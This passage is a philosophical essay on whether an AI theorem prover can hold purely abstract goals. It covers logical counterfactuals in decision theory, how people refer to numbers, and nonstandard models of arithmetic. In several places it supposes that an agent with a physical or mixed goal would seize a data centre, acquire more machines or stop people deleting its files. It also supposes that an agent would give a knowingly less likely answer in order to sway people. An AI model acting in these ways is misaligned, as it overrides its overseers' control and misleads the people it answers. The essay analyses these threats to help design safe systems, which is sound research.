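The theory still has a gap, because to compare "prime" with "not prime", the agent has to suppose that π(*x*) has each value in turn, and one of these suppositions contradicts mathematics. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. In decision theory, the problem of logical counterfactuals is to say what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output.

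A program can go wrong by treating its own output as evidence about the answer. Suppose a program multiplies reliably and has data showing that it does. Before working out 17 × 23, it evaluates 400 as a possible output. Because the program is reliable, an output of 400 would be strong evidence that the product is 400, but an output of 391 would be equally strong evidence for 391. Every answer looks about 99% likely to be right, so the program has no reason to do the multiplication before printing 400. To avoid this, it has to hold the product fixed when it considers different outputs, which means it must represent its output as depending on the product and not the other way round.

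Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent starts with a graph of such dependencies. They write that working out the graph from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to do without the graph, using formal proofs in Peano arithmetic. Their algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one it goes through the available policies, and it returns the first policy for which it finds a proof that choosing it leads to that outcome. Given the function-scoring goal, it would look for a proof that if π(*x*) is "prime", the score is 1. Except where the "if" part is provably false, that requires a proof that the number is prime, so the agent has to do the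 mathematics. (Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it needs an oracle that knows which proofs exist. It is meant as a definition of the best choice.)

The exception can lead the algorithm to choose the wrong policy. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", when High, Medium and Low would give payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never outputs "Medium". Anything follows from a contradiction, so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. The algorithm may then name Medium as the program's best policy.

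This can't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it found a proof that it would never choose some policy, it would also find a proof that the policy leads to the best outcome. It would then choose the policy, contradicting the first proof, so the first proof can't exist if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein still consider the question open, and wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent.

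*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) tries to remove the impossible suppositions altogether. It treats the environment as a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a score, and then searches for the policy with the highest score:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\text{Env}(\pi).$$

In the twin case, Env runs the policy twice. For the function-scoring goal, Env(π) is 1 if π(*x*) = *f*(*x*) and 0 otherwise. Each candidate policy is a different program with its own actual output, so comparing them doesn't require imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336.

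This describes an engineer choosing which program to build better than it describes an agent already running one. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant and rejected it because a predictor predicts the agent's actual function. The agent would have to imagine the predictor behaving as if that function had given the candidate's output, which is another counterpossible. Nesov similarly warns that writing the agent's choice as a parameter hides any part of the environment that computes the same thing under another name.

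For a question about prime numbers, however, neither difficulty seems serious. The agent's output enters the score in only one place, and *f*(*x*) doesn't depend on what anyone predicts about the agent. The agent needs only the dependence that the multiplying program lacked. The difficulties return if *f* describes a world that contains the agent or copies of it, as it might in quila's example of predicting the next symbol in a world.

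Some researchers are still trying to solve the general problem. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes that some logical facts are upstream of others, and that patterns of conditional probability can reveal this order, as they partly do for physical causes. Those patterns disappear once the agent knows the facts, so it would need to forget the facts, perhaps by returning to an earlier stage of its reasoning. One step of the proposed method still relies on intuition. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends ordinary conditional probabilities as the right guide, but concedes that agents who use them do silly things in a test case called Troll Bridge, and offers no finished remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that evaluating counterfactuals requires assumptions, and explicitly includes the functional relations between agents and their environment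 in its definition of equilibrium. Under that definition, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### Whose output?

The function-scoring goal is about the output of π, and the agent has to regard that output as its own. One way to specify π without mentioning a machine is to write out the program. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself. For a trained network, the description would be a mathematical object, a very long string that includes the network's parameters, the rounding rules of its arithmetic and any random numbers it uses to pick its words.

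The shorter description, "whatever this computer outputs", refers to the physical world again. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "my algorithm". It can mean the particular function I actually compute (the *de re* reading) or whichever function I turn out to compute in a given situation (the *de dicto* reading). The *de dicto* reading avoids counterpossibles because I could have been computing a different function, even though no particular function could have had a different output. Kocurek argues that this reading is enough for most human decisions, since people rarely know what their own algorithm is. The *de re* reading may be needed for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

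The *de dicto* reading is the wrong one for safety because an agent could achieve its goal by having its computer run a better program, which would again give it a reason to seize the data centre. Designers who want an abstract goal need the *de re* reading, so they face the unsolved problem that Kocurek's alternative avoids. Kocurek thinks this problem can be solved, for instance by treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean, but accepts that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context.

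It may also be unclear which function a computer is running. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if its users read the sign as we do, but the same sum as ours if they read it the opposite way. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm the calculator runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, not only on its hardware.

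That makes it uncertain whether a given machine is running π, and so whether the function-scoring goal is about that machine's output. The goal itself is still precise, because once π is written out, π(*x*) either equals *f*(*x*) or doesn't. Engineers reading the screen can choose an interpretation that suits their purposes, but the agent still has to identify itself with π, and nothing in mathematics identifies one program as "me". A trained network usually can't consult a list of its own parameters, either. If it thinks of its output as "the answer I give", training may have left it with the *de dicto* goal.

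### Caring about programs when the world may be one

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which came before functional decision theory, gives the most general account of preferences about computations. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out its ingredients: a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a list of programs, the ways each program might run, and a utility function. Write *E* for one complete account of how all the programs on the list run. Let *P*_Y(*E*) be the probability of that account if the agent's algorithm outputs *Y*. On receiving an input, the agent chooses

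$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E).$$

The agent's choice affects every program on the list that uses its algorithm, or another algorithm that always gives the same output, whether or not anyone runs the programs. *P*_Y depends on the agent's "mathematical intuition", which Dai left unspecified, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains.

In this theory, the list for the function-scoring goal needs only one program, which runs π on *x* and compares the result with *f*(*x*). But Dai also treats the physical universe as a program, or a mathematical object, in which the agent's algorithm is embedded. A preference about the universe is then a preference about how that program runs. The world-scoring goal assigns a utility of 1 to every run in which the register ends up holding *f*(*x*), and an agent with that goal would still seize the data centre. An agent that cares only about how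 programs run therefore still cares about our world if our world is on its list.

Dai suggested that the default list should include all mathematical structures, since they might all exist physically or an agent might care about them directly. If our universe is one of these structures, an agent with preferences over all of mathematics can have preferences about us too.

Even a small weight on our world can change an agent's answers. Suppose its utility is

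$$U=U_{\text{function}}(\pi)+\delta\,V(w),$$

where *V*(*w*) is how much it likes the state of our world and δ is small. It still gives "prime" a probability of 0.6 and "not prime" 0.4, so answering "not prime" would cost it 0.2. It will give that answer anyway if people would react to it in a way that raises *V* by more than 0.2/δ. With a δ of 0.01, the reaction has to be worth more than 20.

When the task is to write a proof, any positive δ can be enough to affect which proof the system writes. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, all with a function score of 1, so the weak preference breaks the tie, as it did for the prover with a weak goal about printouts.

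## How people refer to things that cause nothing

The function-scoring goal compares an agent's answer with *f*(*x*), a mathematical value. An agent can have this goal only if something in it refers to *f*(*x*), but mathematical values have no effect on brains or computers. Yet people seem to talk about numbers without difficulty. Philosophers disagree about how people do this, and each explanation implies a condition that a trained system might or might not meet.

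### The argument from causal isolation

A short argument concludes that people don't manage it at all:

1. A speaker can refer to a thing only if the right kind of causal link connects the speaker to it.
2. Abstract objects have no causes or effects.
3. So no speaker refers to an abstract object.

If a goal must refer to what it is about, then no goal is about an abstract object either, and the theorem prover can't have the derivation goal or the truth goal.

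Premise 2 follows from the definition of "abstract". Ordinary names provide support for Premise 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism* gives an example in which two people each had a university friend called John Smith. Both Smiths studied philosophy, married a Mary and had three children. One of the two people mentions that John Smith has got divorced, and the other wrongly concludes that his own friend has. Most of what either could say about John Smith fits both men, but the name seems to refer to a different man when each speaker uses it because each knew a different one.

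The causal theory of reference generalises from such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) divides it into dubbing, which attaches a name to a thing, and borrowing, in which later speakers take over the name and intend to use it for the same thing. Borrowers may know very little about that thing. Saul Kripke, who set out the theory, noted that many people believed Einstein had invented the atomic bomb. Those people still meant Einstein when they used his name, even though the description fits Oppenheimer better.

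The modern debate about mathematics starts with *Mathematical Truth* (Benacerraf, 1973), which places two constraints on any account of the subject. The semantic constraint is that mathematical sentences should work like other sentences. For example, "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" appear to have the same form, so if "New York" names a city, "17" should name a number. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.)

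The epistemological constraint is that people must be able to know some mathematics. Benacerraf held a causal view of both knowledge and reference. In his example, Hermione knows that she is holding a truffle partly because the truffle helps cause her belief. The number 17 doesn't help cause anyone's beliefs, so an account that satisfies the semantic constraint seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible.

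One proposed solution is that a mathematical sentence is true if it follows from chosen axioms. This would largely explain how people know such truths, since they can write out proofs and check them. Benacerraf objected that it doesn't explain how provability is connected to truth. The same gap separates the derivation goal from the truth goal. He also considered Kurt Gödel's suggestion that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He thought this comparison with perception has little content until someone explains how the axioms do so. He concluded that nobody had yet explained mathematical knowledge, not that it is impossible.

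Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Field asks why the mathematical sentences that most mathematicians accept are nearly all true. Mathematicians accept most of these sentences because they follow from axioms, but the truth of the axioms still needs an explanation. Balaguer's *A Platonist Epistemology* (1995) quotes Field's comparison with a person whose beliefs about daily life in a remote Nepalese village are nearly all true, although nothing connects the person with the village.

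David Lewis replied that only knowledge of contingent facts needs a causal explanation. A causal link ensures that people's beliefs would have been different if the facts had been, but mathematical facts couldn't have been different. This reply seems too easy, because someone who believed a theorem only because they read it in a fortune cookie would pass the same test.

Field's challenge is less troubling for the derivation goal than for the truth goal, because we can explain why Lean's verdicts match the existence of derivations. Engineers built Lean to follow the rules, and a file that passes the check spells out a derivation. The derivation goal also doesn't require the axioms to be true, so the part of the challenge about their truth doesn't arise.

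### How far the argument gets

Lewis also thought that if causal accounts of knowledge "are put forward as general theories, then mathematics refutes them", and W. D. Hart said much the same about reference. Their argument is reasonable, because people may be more certain that they can refer to 17 than that any philosophical theory is correct. But that certainty doesn't explain how they refer to it.

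A more specific weakness is that causal theorists usually allow people to dub things by description. In Kripke's example (which isn't quite accurate as history), the astronomer Le Verrier gave the name "Neptune" to whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Kripke treated π similarly. If a description is enough for a dubbing, premise 1 is false.

Roland (2010), in *Nominalism and Causal Theories of Reference*, therefore strengthens the argument by assuming that every dubbing needs substantial causal contact. Even with that assumption, the argument rules out less than its supporters hope. The people who named the Republican Party in 1854 were in contact with one another, and so with the party, although the party has outlived them all. Taxonomists who had met some tigers could name the species. Someone at a crayon factory could name a shade of blue by pointing to a sample.

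A critic might object that this contact is only indirect, through members, specimens or samples. Roland replies that J. J. Thomson's contact with electrons in 1897 was also indirect, because he observed cathode rays reacting to electric and magnetic forces. Anyone who says indirect contact is not enough for naming something must also deny that Thomson could name the electron.

People can't refer to pure mathematical objects, such as numbers, by pointing to an instance, and perhaps they can't refer to possibilities that never come about this way either. In Roland's view, a pure mathematical object has no instances, so people can't pick out 17 the way they can pick out a species by pointing to a tiger.

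Derivations are an intermediate case. Justin Clarke-Doane, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that proofs are abstract and so are no easier to know about than numbers. But Roland says that people can name types of words and sentences through their instances. A derivation is such a type, and each file that contains it is an instance. So even under a strict causal theory, people, and perhaps provers, seem able to refer to any derivation that someone has written down.

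The derivation goal requires more than that, because it is the goal that *some* valid derivation exists. Most derivations have no physical instances, and many are too long to fit in the observable universe. To include these, a speaker needs the general idea of a finite string of symbols, which is about as mathematical as the idea of a number.

### Naming a number by description

If descriptions can fix reference, a theory might supply them. Linsky and Zalta propose that a term κ in a mathematical theory *T* refers according to the principle

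$$\kappa_T=\iota x\,\big(A!x\ \&\ \forall F\,(xF\equiv T\models F\kappa_T)\big).$$

Here ι*x* means "the *x* such that", *A*!*x* means that *x* is abstract, and *xF* means that *x* "encodes" the property *F*. An abstract object encodes the properties that characterise it, but it need not have them in the ordinary way. Sherlock Holmes, for instance, encodes being a detective without being one in the ordinary way. So κ refers to the abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that κ has according to *T*. The number 1 of Peano arithmetic encodes whatever that theory proves about 1. Linsky and Zalta's axioms guarantee that exactly one object fits each description of this form.

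In a 2017 paper, Buijsman asked how much a speaker has to know to use such a description. He also argued that reference would be unstable, because someone who came to believe that 1 is prime would be describing an object with different properties, and so talking about a different object. Two people who disagreed about a number might then be discussing different numbers.

Linsky and Zalta reply that the theory fixes the description, whatever anyone believes. They compare a person who sees "Dr. Lauben" on a sign and forms many beliefs about him without knowing that he has lost his licence and left the building. The beliefs are false but still about Lauben. The causal chain for an ordinary name goes back to a dubbing, while the chain for a mathematical name goes back to someone's introduction of a theory. A speaker needs to know only that κ is a well-defined term of a consistent theory, and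 a layperson can mean whatever mathematicians mean. A learned system could meet this light condition, provided that it can inherit names from people at all.

This answers Buijsman well but leaves a gap. Linsky and Zalta start from the fact that people understand theories and can refer to them by name, but on their view a theory is also an abstract object. The chain leads back to a physical event, somebody writing down axioms, and the step from that event to the abstract theory still needs an explanation.

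On this account, "true in Peano arithmetic" means the same as "a theorem of Peano arithmetic", so if the prover's truth goal concerns the numbers of that theory, it is the same as the derivation goal.

### Forks and knives

Wright, in *The Metaphysics and Epistemology of Abstraction*, defends an approach that he and Bob Hale developed from the work of Gottlob Frege. They don't look for a link between speakers and numbers. Instead, they ask how sentences about numbers get their meaning. Their main example is Hume's principle:

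$$\#F=\#G\ \leftrightarrow\ F\approx G.$$

#*F* is the number of *F*s, and *F* ≈ *G* means that some relation pairs each *F* with exactly one *G* and each *G* with exactly one *F*.

Suppose a table has a fork to the left of each plate and a knife to the right. A child who can't count can still see that each fork goes with one knife and each knife with one fork. The relation "lies beside the same plate as" pairs them off, so the right-hand side of the principle is true. By the principle, the number of forks is the number of knives. This is an identity statement, like "Hesperus is Phosphorus", so if it is true, "the number of forks" must refer to something. The child needed only facts about cutlery to establish the identity. If someone takes a knife away, the pairing fails and the numbers differ.

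Frege kept arithmetic from depending on how many physical objects there are by letting the numbers themselves be counted. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves. One is the number of things identical to zero, two is the number of things identical to zero or one, and so on. With second-order logic, which can generalise about properties and relations as well as objects, Hume's principle yields the usual axioms of arithmetic.

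George Boolos asked what guarantees that phrases beginning with "the number of" refer to anything. The right-hand side of the principle is only about forks and knives, but the left-hand side implies that there is also a number. He compared the principle to "the present king of France is a royal", which may sound true by definition but doesn't guarantee that France has a king. Wright answers that pairing the forks with the knives is conceptually sufficient for the number of forks to be the number of knives, so no further metaphysical assumption is needed.

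Whether this works depends on which principles people may adopt as definitions. Frege's principle about sets had a similar form and led to a contradiction, so the form doesn't guarantee consistency. Wright sets aside this "Bad Company" problem, along with the "Julius Caesar" problem, which is that such principles may not specify enough about what the new objects are. For example, Hume's principle settles whether the number of forks is the number of knives, but not whether the number of forks is Julius Caesar. For a prover, the more troubling question would be whether a number is a pattern of bits in a register.

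A speaker must already understand pairing and must treat Hume's principle as fixing the meaning of "number". A learned system could acquire the habit of inferring each side of the principle from the other, and it would meet both requirements if understanding means using the words correctly.

Øystein Linnebo takes a related approach in *Thin Objects* (2018). He calls an object "thin" if its existence demands very little of the world. To refer to one, a speaker needs a criterion of identity, which determines whether two signs present the same object. Linnebo defines the natural numbers as positions in an ordering, using a different abstraction principle from Hume's. "4" and "IV" present the same number because each comes fourth in its own sequence of numerals. People also need a criterion of identity for physical objects, for instance to recognise that the front door and the back garden wall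 belong to one house.

However, someone who sorts numerals correctly may be talking only about numerals. In that case, "4 is IV" means only that the two marks are interchangeable. The same doubt applies to a prover that treats two files as one derivation whenever they contain the same symbols in the same order. Doing so would help a prover whose goals concern derivations, but also one that only catalogues files. A learned system can sort numerals this way, so it could meet Linnebo's condition if that skill is enough for reference.

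### If every possible number exists

Balaguer accepts Field's challenge and answers it with "full-blooded" platonism. Platonism in mathematics is the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract and don't depend on us. Balaguer's version adds that every mathematical object that could possibly exist does exist.

If every possible village existed, people could form true beliefs about one, such as the Nepalese village in Field's example, simply by imagining it consistently. On this view, every possible mathematical object does exist, so any consistent theory describes some part of the mathematical realm. Mathematicians are fairly good at rejecting inconsistent theories, and they can do this without contact with abstract objects. The theories they accept will therefore usually be true of something.

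This may look like luck, since few mathematicians have heard of full-blooded platonism. Balaguer replies that vision likewise gives people reliable beliefs if there is a physical world of the right sort, whether or not they have proved that there is one.

Balaguer's view makes too many statements true. If the other standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when we add either the axiom of choice, a once-disputed principle about sets, or its denial. Balaguer concludes that the axiom and its denial are both true, but of different kinds of sets. He accepts that even "2 + 2 = 5" may be true of some objects, and says that people who call it false mean that it is false of the standard numbers. He adds that what counts as standard "depends upon facts about us".

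Full-blooded platonism makes reference very loose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "schematic", because any objects in the right arrangement will serve as the numbers. If a sentence only had to be true of some objects or other, a prover that aims at truth could satisfy its goal far too easily. The goal has to be about the standard numbers, and full-blooded platonism doesn't explain how anyone singles them out.

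To refer to abstract objects, a speaker needs only a consistent conception of them. A learned system could meet this condition by working within a consistent theory, as a prover that uses Lean almost certainly does.

### Seeing a set of eggs

Penelope Maddy once argued that people can see some mathematical objects. In her example, someone who opens a refrigerator and sees three eggs also sees the set of three eggs, which is in the same place.

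At any moment, light reaches the eye from only the front of an object, but people see a whole, lasting object. To explain this, Maddy proposed that experience and the brain's structure at birth together produce groups of neurons that act as object-detectors. Repeated experience of collections could likewise produce set-detectors. People would then be in causal contact with a set through its members, much as taxonomists are with a species through its specimens.

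According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* (2004), Maddy's view puts infinitely many sets in the same place as each egg: the set containing the egg, the set containing that set, and so on. The same light reaches the eye from all of them, so it is hard to say what would make a detector respond to one of these sets and not to another, or to just the egg. *paper review mathematical truth*, an online review of Benacerraf's article, reports a related doubt that putting two items next to two others to learn that 2 + 2 = 4 may give people knowledge of the items but not of the numbers. Maddy's proposal, which she no longer defends, also doesn't cover the empty set, because it has no members to look at.

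Other philosophers keep the idea that mathematics begins with perception but drop the claim that people see abstract objects. In Stewart Shapiro's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people look at one stroke, two strokes and three strokes, and recognise in each a pattern that other things can share. They then abstract the structure of the natural numbers from a series of such patterns. The number 3 is a position in that structure, as shortstop is a position in baseball.

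Both versions require experiencing many collections and recognising what they have in common. A learned system could do this for small collections, because neural networks are good at recognising patterns. For large numbers, people and networks have to generalise from a few examples to an endless series, which is much harder to explain.

### If there are no numbers

Field concluded that there are no mathematical objects. On his view, called fictionalism, "There is a prime number between 1000 and 1010" is literally false because there are no prime numbers. Fictionalists can still say that 1009 is prime according to arithmetic, just as Holmes lives in Baker Street according to the stories. So people can do mathematics without referring to numbers. They only have to understand the theory and work out what follows from it, which a learned system that proves theorems can already do.

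The best-known objection comes from W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam. They argued that scientists can't state their best theories without mathematics, so anyone who believes those theories should also believe in the mathematical objects they require. Field tried to show that science could do without such objects, and philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeded.

Fictionalism causes problems for abstract goals if they are taken literally. Consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If there are no numbers, there are no exceptions, so the conjecture is true. But for the same reason, it is true that every even number is odd. A prover with the truth goal would have nothing left to do on either sentence. A prover with the derivation goal, however, could never succeed, because a derivation is an abstract object and none exist if there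 are no abstract objects.

A nominalist therefore has to restate these goals, and some restatements are safer than others. On Putnam and Hellman's reading, the derivation goal becomes something like "it is logically possible for someone to write out a valid derivation". The prover cannot change what is logically possible, so this goal still gives it no reason to interfere with the world. The definition of an abstract goal would only need to include facts about logical possibility too.

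A stricter nominalist might say that a derivation is nothing more than actual marks on paper or in a computer. The derivation goal would then be that such marks exist somewhere. This is a physical goal, and it would give the prover a reason to create files and prevent people from deleting them.

Engineers wouldn't have to settle whether numbers exist before building a safe prover. If abstract objects cause nothing, the prover's circuits work the same way whether or not such objects exist. A platonist and a nominalist could therefore use the same experiments to test whether the prover tries to protect its files.

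### Two piles of apples

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky (2012) distinguishes causal reference, logical reference, and mixed reference, which combines the first two. Causal reference picks out physical things by tracing causes back to them, such as the apples that cause someone to see apples. Logical reference picks out what follows from axioms, or the structures that axioms describe, though it is disputed whether axioms can single out a structure.

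In his example, there are two apples in one pile and three in another, and someone says that multiplying the numbers of apples gives six. The table holds only five apples, so there is no group of six to point to. But the statement isn't pure mathematics, because if someone takes an apple from the larger pile, the product becomes 2 × 2 = 4 and the statement is false. To check it, a person has to find the apples, count each pile and then multiply as the axioms of arithmetic require. The statement therefore combines causal reference to the apples with logical reference to multiplication.

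Yudkowsky expects that philosophers will eventually be able to express everything meaningful in terms of physical and logical reference. Some commenters asked why there should be exactly two kinds, and one suggested experiences as another. He answered that these two are "crisp" and the proposed additions are not. This answer is a good reason to continue the project, but it doesn't show that the project will succeed.

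Logical reference also needs explaining. Benacerraf had warned that explaining arithmetic in terms of sets raises the same questions about the sets, and they arise again for the structures that axioms describe. For mixed reference, a speaker needs causal contact with the physical things and some grasp of the axioms. A learned system with a camera could have the causal contact, and it could grasp the axioms if storing and applying them is enough.

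The distinction is most useful for classifying goals. The printout goal involves causal reference to a computer, while the function-scoring goal involves only logical reference. The world-scoring goal, that a particular register contains *f*(*x*), is mixed because, like the statement about the apples, it depends on both a mathematical fact and the state of the physical world.

Mixed goals are easy to mistake for abstract ones. The goal "prove as many theorems as possible" is partly about what a machine has done, so an agent with this goal has a reason to acquire more machines. Even a perfect account of how systems refer to numbers would therefore not be enough for safety, because a system could refer to numbers and still have a physical goal.

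### The example of mathematicians

Perhaps we can show that abstract goals are possible without first having a theory of reference. People learn mathematics through physical causes, such as lectures, books and praise, and some of them come to care whether a conjecture is true. If physical causes can produce this concern in a brain, they might also produce it in an artificial network.

Mathematicians seem to want more than approval, though a sceptic could deny this. A mathematician who won prizes for proving a famous conjecture, then discovered a fatal error that nobody else would ever notice, would probably be dismayed, even though she would keep the prizes and everyone's admiration. Few mathematicians would take a pill that made them falsely certain they had settled a conjecture. The simplest explanation is that they care about something that depends on the mathematics itself. This is a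 good reason to doubt the argument from causal isolation, even for people who can't say which reply to it is correct.

It is less clear that mathematicians care about something purely abstract. The wish to know whether a conjecture is true is a mixed goal, like the world-scoring goal, because knowing is a state of a brain. That wish can give a mathematician a reason to seek grants and computing time.

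No person cares only about mathematics. People have needs and attachments long before they hear of a proof. The analogy with people therefore supports the claim that a learned system could care about a mathematical fact, but not the claim that it could care about nothing else, which Mennen's toy-world design requires.

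## Whether axioms and practice pick out one structure

Even if people can refer to numbers, it is still unclear which numbers they refer to, because the usual axioms fit other structures besides the standard numbers. The standard numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each finitely many steps after zero. The other structures begin the same way but also contain extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting. This matters for the theorem prover because a derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, and what counts as finite differs between these structures.

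### Numbers beyond the numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a first-order theory, which means that its sentences can generalise about numbers but not about collections of numbers. It therefore can't state the principle of induction once, for all collections. Instead it has a separate axiom for each formula φ:

$$\big(\varphi(0)\wedge\forall x(\varphi(x)\to\varphi(x+1))\big)\to\forall x\,\varphi(x).$$

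We can show that these axioms allow extra numbers by adding a new name *c* and infinitely many new axioms: *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on. Proofs are finite, so a proof of a contradiction from this longer list would use only finitely many of the axioms. But any finite number of the new axioms can be satisfied by making *c* large enough. If the largest is *c* > 1,000, for example, *c* can be 1,001. So the longer list is consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. In this model, which logicians call nonstandard, *c* is larger than every standard number.

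Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012) describes what these models look like. Every extra number has a successor and a predecessor, so it belongs to a chain that is infinite in both directions. If *w* is an extra number, then *w* + *w* is larger than *w* + 3, *w* + 4 and so on, so it belongs to a later chain, and half of *w* belongs to an earlier one. Between any two chains there is always another. Adding more first-order axioms wouldn't rule out extra numbers, because the argument about *c* works even if we start with every true first-order sentence of arithmetic.

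### A "proof" of a contradiction

If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. We can therefore add the sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1" to PA without creating a contradiction, and the resulting theory has a model. In this model, some number *p* satisfies the formula for "*p* encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". This *p* must be nonstandard, because a standard number would decode into a real proof, and there is none. The "proof" it encodes has a nonstandard number of lines.

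The same thing happens with a program that goes through all PA proofs in order and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever. In the model, it halts after a nonstandard number of steps, which is larger than every standard natural number.

Anything follows from a contradiction, and PA can prove this about its own proofs, so every sentence has a "proof" in this model. If a prover's notion of "finite" matched this model's, its goal of deriving a sentence would already be met for every sentence.

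The two notions of derivation differ only on sentences that have no real proof, because every real derivation has a standard number as its code and every model of PA contains the standard numbers. They agree about every file that anyone could submit to Lean. A goal about nonstandard derivations is also still abstract, and it gives the prover no more reason to take over the computer that runs Lean than a goal about ordinary derivations does.

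The goal would be less useful. Suppose *f*(*x*) in the function-scoring goal is whether a certain program halts. If halting at a nonstandard time counts, "it halts" could be the right answer for a program that would never stop on its own when run on a real computer.

The truth goal has a similar problem. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA can't prove it. Then some model of PA contains a nonstandard even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, ask whether an impossibly fast computer could settle what the conjecture means. The computer checks every even number within two minutes, for instance by doing each check in half the time of the previous one. If it finds no exception, it has confirmed each instance, but PA can already prove each true instance. To conclude that the conjecture holds for all numbers, people also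 need the rule that whatever is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on is true of every number. That rule already excludes nonstandard numbers, so the computer's checks don't explain why they are excluded.

### Generalising about every property

Warren and Waxman (2016) argue in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy* that if people mean the standard numbers, something must explain why, and the explanation must come either from the world or from human practice. Numbers have no effects, so they can't help explain what people mean. A computer could seemingly simulate human practice, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory whose theorems a computer could list settles every sentence of arithmetic. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose deny that human thought is limited in this way, but their objection can't apply to a neural network, which is itself a computation.

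The most popular explanation appeals to second-order logic, with its generalisations about properties. In Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), someone tries to explain numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The logician keeps imagining the wrong structure, such as two numbers that are each other's successors, and the speaker adds a rule to exclude each one. To exclude extra chains, they finally adopt the second-order axiom of induction:

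$$\forall P\,\big[\big(P(0)\wedge\forall x(P(x)\to P(x+1))\big)\to\forall x\,P(x)\big].$$

Let *P* be the property of being a standard number. Zero has it, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. The axiom then implies that every number has it, so there are no extra chains. The axiom and the rules about zero and successors together fix the structure "up to isomorphism", meaning that any two structures that obey them match exactly, number for number.

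The economist Steven Landsburg replied that the proof of this uniqueness requires a good deal of set theory. He thought Yudkowsky had explained numbers by taking sets for granted, although people studied numbers for thousands of years before they studied sets. This objection is serious because the axiom rules out nonstandard models only if "every property" includes the property of being a standard number. We can insist that the phrase means all properties, or all sets of numbers, but set theory has nonstandard models too.

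Writing down an induction axiom is not enough to pick out one structure, even in Lean, where the principle of induction covers all properties of natural numbers and a good prover uses it constantly. Lean checks proofs by a fixed set of rules, and if those rules are consistent, they also have interpretations in which Lean's "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones.

Vann McGee, Charles Parsons and Shaughan Lavine have defended a more modest version that doesn't mention all properties. A speaker commits to using induction with any predicate, including ones that enter the language later. Suppose Ann and Bob both do this and learn each other's words. Ann's zero corresponds to Bob's zero, and if one of her numbers corresponds to one of his, her next number corresponds to his next number. By induction, each of her numbers corresponds to one of his. Bob can argue in the same way, so their numbers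 have the same structure.

This explains well why Ann and Bob can't discover that they mean different things by "number". A model could likewise apply induction to whatever new vocabulary its users introduce. But the argument doesn't show that Ann and Bob mean the standard numbers, since an outsider could interpret both of them as talking about the same nonstandard ones. Critics whom Warren and Waxman cite add that this version amounts to a fragment of second-order logic, and a fragment could hardly settle what "number" refers to any better than full second-order logic does.

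Button and Walsh have developed a related view, "internalism", which relies on uniqueness results stated and proved within second-order logic. In *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, Picollo and Waxman accept that internalism arguably explains how people pick out unique structures, but argue that this isn't enough to account for determinacy.

### Numbers as things we can add

Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, look to a more ordinary skill. People calculate with numbers, and if we couldn't add certain objects even in principle, those objects wouldn't be numbers. Tennenbaum's theorem turns this into an argument, because the only model of PA in which a program can compute addition is the standard one. (Strictly, the theorem concerns models whose members can be put in a list. A program couldn't work with the others at all.)

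The theorem holds because, as Smith (2014) explains in *Tennenbaum’s Theorem*, nonstandard models can encode sets that no program can decide. For instance, a nonstandard number *c* can encode an infinite set of primes, namely the standard primes that divide it, and every nonstandard model has a *c* for which no program can decide this set. Suppose a program could add in such a model. To find out whether 7 divides *c*, it could search for a number *d* and a remainder *r* below 7 such that

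$$d+d+d+d+d+d+d+r=c,$$

and then check whether *r* is zero. The same method would work for every prime, so the program would decide a set that no program can decide. Addition in the model is therefore not computable.

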